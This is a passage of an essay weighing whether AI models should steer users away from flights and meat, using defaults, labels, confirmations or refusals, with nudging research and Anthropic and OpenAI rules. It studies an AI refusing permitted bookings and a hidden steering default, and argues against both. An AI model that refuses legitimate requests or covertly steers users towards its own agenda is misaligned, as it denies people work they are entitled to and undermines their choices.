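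If the sentence persuades nobody, the 4,200 hours are wasted, so its wording matters, as it did in the Irish flight experiment. Repeating it on every booking would make it a lecture. Users already dislike this kind of padding. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a March update that reduced unnecessary caveats in one of its models in response to user feedback.

Putting the train first in a list is hard to object to, because something has to come first. Sorting by price, speed or the travel firm's commission also favours somebody. Users may assume the top option is the cheapest or the most convenient, but the assistant can prevent this by saying how it sorted the list.

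With a default, the user gets one option unless she asks for another. For example, the assistant plans her weekend around a train unless she says she would rather fly. A default may achieve as much as a refusal while restricting users much less. Suppose the developer could either refuse 5 million flights or make the train the default for the same trips, and one in ten people who accept the train later fly anyway. If 80 per cent of the refused flights are taken anyway, refusal stops 1 million flights, and the default stops as many if about 22 per cent of travellers accept it. If 95 per cent are taken anyway, fewer than 6 per cent need to accept the default. So the more users get around a refusal, the fewer need to accept a default for it to stop as many flights.

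Asking for confirmation makes most sense when the user has a purpose of her own that the request may defeat. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user has told the assistant not to let him order sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a lava cake, the assistant checks whether he wants to override his own rule, and orders the cake if he does. A traveller could set herself a rule about flying in the same way. (thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more tightly than this.)

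Everyone else mostly finds an extra question a nuisance and soon learns to click through it. Some assistants already have a review step that could show the information. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, explains that users of ChatGPT Wallet check the merchant, the items and the total before authorising a purchase. A line about the train on such a screen would inform users without adding a step.

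Refusal suits requests like how to make a poisonous gas, because the rare dangerous user would struggle to get equally good help elsewhere. But if an assistant refuses to help with flights, its developer loses the chance to influence the people it turns away. If a million of them move to a rival for good, the assistant can't suggest a train for any of their later trips.

Giving regulators the total answers the complaints about fairness and authority. The developer knows things that a transport ministry might not, such as how many people ask for each route and how many accept the train when the prices are equal. It can publish those totals without revealing anybody's conversations. But a company could also use its report as an excuse for doing no more, even if nothing changes.

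### How strongly defaults and labels work

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies of small changes to how people make choices and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, where *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who choose something from 50 to about 67 per cent. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had larger average effects than information.

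The average was probably much too high, because journals prefer striking results and studies that found nothing often stay unpublished. Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for this bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04, which would raise a rate of 50 per cent to less than 52. The evidence for structural changes was too mixed to settle whether they work. Some measures may still work well despite an average near zero, since the studies covered measures as different as pension forms and cafeteria layouts.

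*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) found a similar gap without needing a statistical correction. It used the full records, including unpublished trials, of two American organisations that test such measures for governments. Measures in academic journals raised the share of people doing the intended thing by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in the organisations' own 126 trials. Most of those trials tested letters, emails and similar messages, so they are better evidence about a sentence about emissions than about a default.

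Defaults have more evidence of their own. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68. The effects varied widely and were smaller for environmental choices than for consumer choices.

The most impressive result for a green default comes from a trial with about 42,000 German households that were choosing an electricity contract on a supplier's website. In *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, Ebeling and Lotz (2015) reported that 69 per cent took renewable power when the box for it was already ticked, compared with about 7 per cent when they had to tick it themselves. In *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults*, Liebe and colleagues (2021) found that about 80 per cent of customers in Switzerland stayed with a green default and that the effect lasted at least four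 years.

But a default for weekend trips will probably move far fewer people than one for electricity. A household signs an electricity contract once, and its lamps work the same whoever supplies the power, while a traveller chooses again for each trip and notices whether she is on a train or a plane.

Plant-based meals show how much the setting matters. *Nudging healthy and sustainable food choices* (Hansen et al., 2021) describes trials that changed conference lunch registration so that guests received a vegetarian meal unless they asked for meat. In one trial, the vegetarian share rose from 2 to 87 per cent. There was almost no leakage at that lunch because guests ate the food the organisers had ordered, but nobody measured what they ate for dinner.

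Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) were stricter in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, including only randomised trials that recorded what people ate at least a day after the measure began. Across 112 measures of several types, the average effect was 0.07. The estimate that ChatGPT could spare nine million animals a year assumed a 30 per cent response, far below the conference result and far above what these longer trials suggest. An assistant's recipe default falls somewhere between the two settings, because the user still does the shopping.

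A developer that hasn't run its own trial should therefore assume that a sentence changes the choices of at most one or two people in a hundred. A default might change the choices of several times as many, but the evidence isn't enough to tell how many.

### What developers' rules imply

As of June 2026, Claude's constitution contained reasons on both sides. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh harm to society and animal welfare, and it ranks ethical conduct above helpfulness when the two really conflict. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to consider its counterfactual impact, meaning how much its help changes when the user could get the same thing elsewhere. This is close to the effect that remains after leakage, and it is small for an ordinary flight booking.

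Anthropic warns against moralising to people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, and it rejects "refuse-if-in-doubt" help. It has also found that training a model to behave in one narrow way often changes its behaviour more broadly, which is a further reason to avoid a blanket rule about emissions. A model that always had to recommend professional help, even when that didn't serve the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than the person's needs. A model that always had to mention carbon might likewise become preachy about subjects unrelated to travel.

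In the constitution, Anthropic also warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The more users a developer might lead to take fewer flights, the more people's choices it would be shaping. Anthropic treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. This rules out hiding cheap flights, but not a default that Claude openly explains.

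OpenAI's rules leave less room for the model to pursue a social goal on its own. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published the newest version of its Model Spec, which is now built around five values, and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Both descriptions could cover a stranger harmed by emissions.

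Yet OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. In the passage thezvi quotes, it says a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences a user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. So an assistant built on OpenAI's model could mention the train, but it couldn't book a train ticket because it predicted she would approve after thinking about the climate for long enough.

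The new version also covers preferences that a user has mentioned before. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use an earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, as long as it states that assumption and lets the user correct it. Likewise, if a traveller has said that she tries to avoid flying, the assistant can list the train first. If she hasn't said so, ranking her options by emissions reflects someone else's priorities.

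A travel firm could supply those priorities. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives developers broad latitude over the model's behaviour, and OpenAI trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. This approach relies on leakage to protect users. A rail-first travel site would be a legitimate product under it, since anyone who dislikes the site can go elsewhere.

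Earlier OpenAI documents suggest that its assistant should be restrained in steering users. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about the February 2025 version, listed "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the principles. In March 2026 OpenAI added that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. For example, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first making the user justify the business. Tobacco does more harm than weekend flights, so it would be odd for the same model to make travellers justify a holiday.

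OpenAI also has a rule about controlling and communicating side effects. The factors it listed in March, such as minimising irreversible actions and reducing bad surprises, concern surprises for the user more than harm to strangers. They would justify telling her that a ticket is non-refundable more clearly than they would justify mentioning emissions. Since October, the rule has had only user-level authority, so a user can explicitly switch it off. Even if it did cover emissions, she could tell the assistant to stop mentioning them.

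These rules describe what companies intend their models to do. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that its current models don't yet fully reflect the update. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Planning a weekend for someone who has never mentioned the climate is one such case.

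The public doesn't agree on the underlying question either. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI and vote on one another's proposals. The votes divided people into two groups, and the organisers kept rules that both groups supported. Neither a proposal to put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights nor one to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare won agreement across the groups.

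Those proposals were abstract, and someone who rejects both might still accept a default that is easy to change. The result does count against a developer that refuses to help with flights and claims the public wants it to put the collective first, and equally against one that claims the public wants total silence about harm to others. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that over 1,000 people worldwide largely agreed with its Model Spec, but people can accept most of a company's rules and still disagree about this conflict.

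### Are low-emission defaults paternalistic?

The best argument for plant-based or low-emission defaults is that an assistant can't avoid having some default. If a user asks for a dinner idea without mentioning meat, the assistant has to choose whether to include it. A model that follows the habits in its training text will suggest plenty of chicken, but those habits formed without anyone weighing the harm. When the user would be equally happy with either dish, the assistant can choose the one that does less harm to animals and the climate without making her worse off, and she can still ask for chicken.

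*Brave New Nudge*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, criticizes a similar proposal by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His "Choice Engines" are AI systems that know a person's biases and gaps in knowledge and steer her towards better choices while leaving her free to choose otherwise. Sunstein accepts that this is paternalism but thinks the opt-out keeps it compatible with liberty. The essay disagrees, because even with an opt-out the system steers people towards choices they wouldn't have made by themselves.

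Paternalism normally means interfering with someone for her own good. An assistant that suggests lentils to protect the user's heart is being paternalistic. If it suggests them to spare chickens, it is protecting third parties, as a speed limit outside a school does. Most of the defaults that a model's total effect might justify are of this second kind, so they aren't paternalistic. The underlying worry remains, because a company would still be using its position between a person and her choices to promote its own view on a contested moral question.

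An opt-out answers this worry only if the user notices it. If a default works mainly because people don't realise they have a choice, it is hidden steering, however easy it is to opt out. But disclosure doesn't necessarily make a default ineffective. In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018), Bruns and colleagues gave people money and a preset donation to climate protection. Telling them that the preset might influence their decision, or what it was for, didn't significantly reduce its effect. If that holds for assistants too, developers gain little by hiding a default's influence or purpose.

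*Position* proposes another way to get permission, which is to let users choose the assistant's role. It can be a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them or a coach that challenges them. A user who picks the coach has invited comments about her flights. The paper warns that heavy-handed guidance can provoke people into resisting it, and here a user might book the flight out of annoyance. But people who choose a coach probably care about the climate already, so an opt-in role changes less than a default for everyone.

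### "Book this flight"

Suppose somebody asks an assistant for the 8.10 flight from Madrid to Barcelona on Friday. High-speed trains make the journey in about two and a half hours, so she has a good alternative.

Her argument that the plane will fly anyway is weak, because giving up the seat would cut emissions by about 60 kg, as in the earlier example. At the €200 a tonne assumed earlier, that is €12 of harm. But she has named the flight, so the decision is almost entirely hers, not the developer's.

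With 80 per cent leakage, a refusal prevents an average of 12 kg of emissions, or €2.40 of harm. Each traveller who gives up the flight prevents €12 of harm. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if those travellers lose less than €12 each on average, even if we ignore the inconvenience to the other four in five. The train's own emissions weaken the case for refusal further, as do the complaints about fairness and need.

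The assistant should book the flight. If there is a review screen, the assistant can add one line comparing the train's emissions, price and city-centre journey time with the flight's, unless she has already seen the comparison. It should say nothing if there is no practical train. It should ask for confirmation only if she has set herself a rule about flying, and stop mentioning emissions if she tells it to.

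This would reverse if the assistant were an employer's travel tool and staff couldn't claim for trips they booked elsewhere. Leakage would then be close to zero, and refusal would save about as much per person as a traveller's own decision not to fly. The employer would also be paying for the ticket, so it would have the authority to require the train, with exceptions for people who need to fly.

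### "Plan a weekend away"

Somebody in Brussels asks for a weekend away and mentions only a budget. Each plane seat has the same effect as before, but the assistant now influences whether the person flies at all. It can choose the train to Amsterdam over a plane to Milan, so the developer is responsible for much more of the result.

Suppose a trial shows that, for every 1,000 such requests, planning around a train leads 150 people to take one instead of flying. If 10 per cent of them later fly anyway, 135 flights disappear. After pass-through and the trains' own emissions, this saves about 5.4 tonnes, which avoids €1,080 of harm. If each of the other 850 people spends ten seconds asking for something different, and their time is worth €15 an hour, they lose €35 in total. The default is worthwhile if the 150 who accept the train lose less than about €7 each.

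People who accept the train knowing that they could fly probably lose nothing, since they agreed to it, but people who didn't notice the choice may lose something. Suppose a hidden default moved another 150 travellers to the train, each of whom would have paid €20 to avoid it. This would prevent another €1,080 of harm from emissions but cost the travellers €3,000, so hiding the default would do more harm than good even though it saved more carbon.

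An open default also resolves most complaints about fairness. A traveller who needs to fly can say so without giving a reason, and nobody has secretly worked against her. She may still object that users of other assistants don't face the same default, but typing one sentence is a small burden.

The assistant should therefore plan around the train where the journey is comparable in time and price, and explain why in a sentence. It should also show a flight, with its price and journey time, and switch to it as soon as she asks. If she prefers flying, it should remember that for her next trip. Under OpenAI's rules, the company's general-purpose assistant probably has to show the two plans side by side, with neither as the default, unless she has mentioned an interest in emissions or a travel firm has chosen to put rail first.

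The developer should first test the default on half its users, and ask all users a few weeks later how they travelled. It should also ask those who took the train whether they would choose it again. If many wish they had flown, the developer should drop the default and go back to listing both options.
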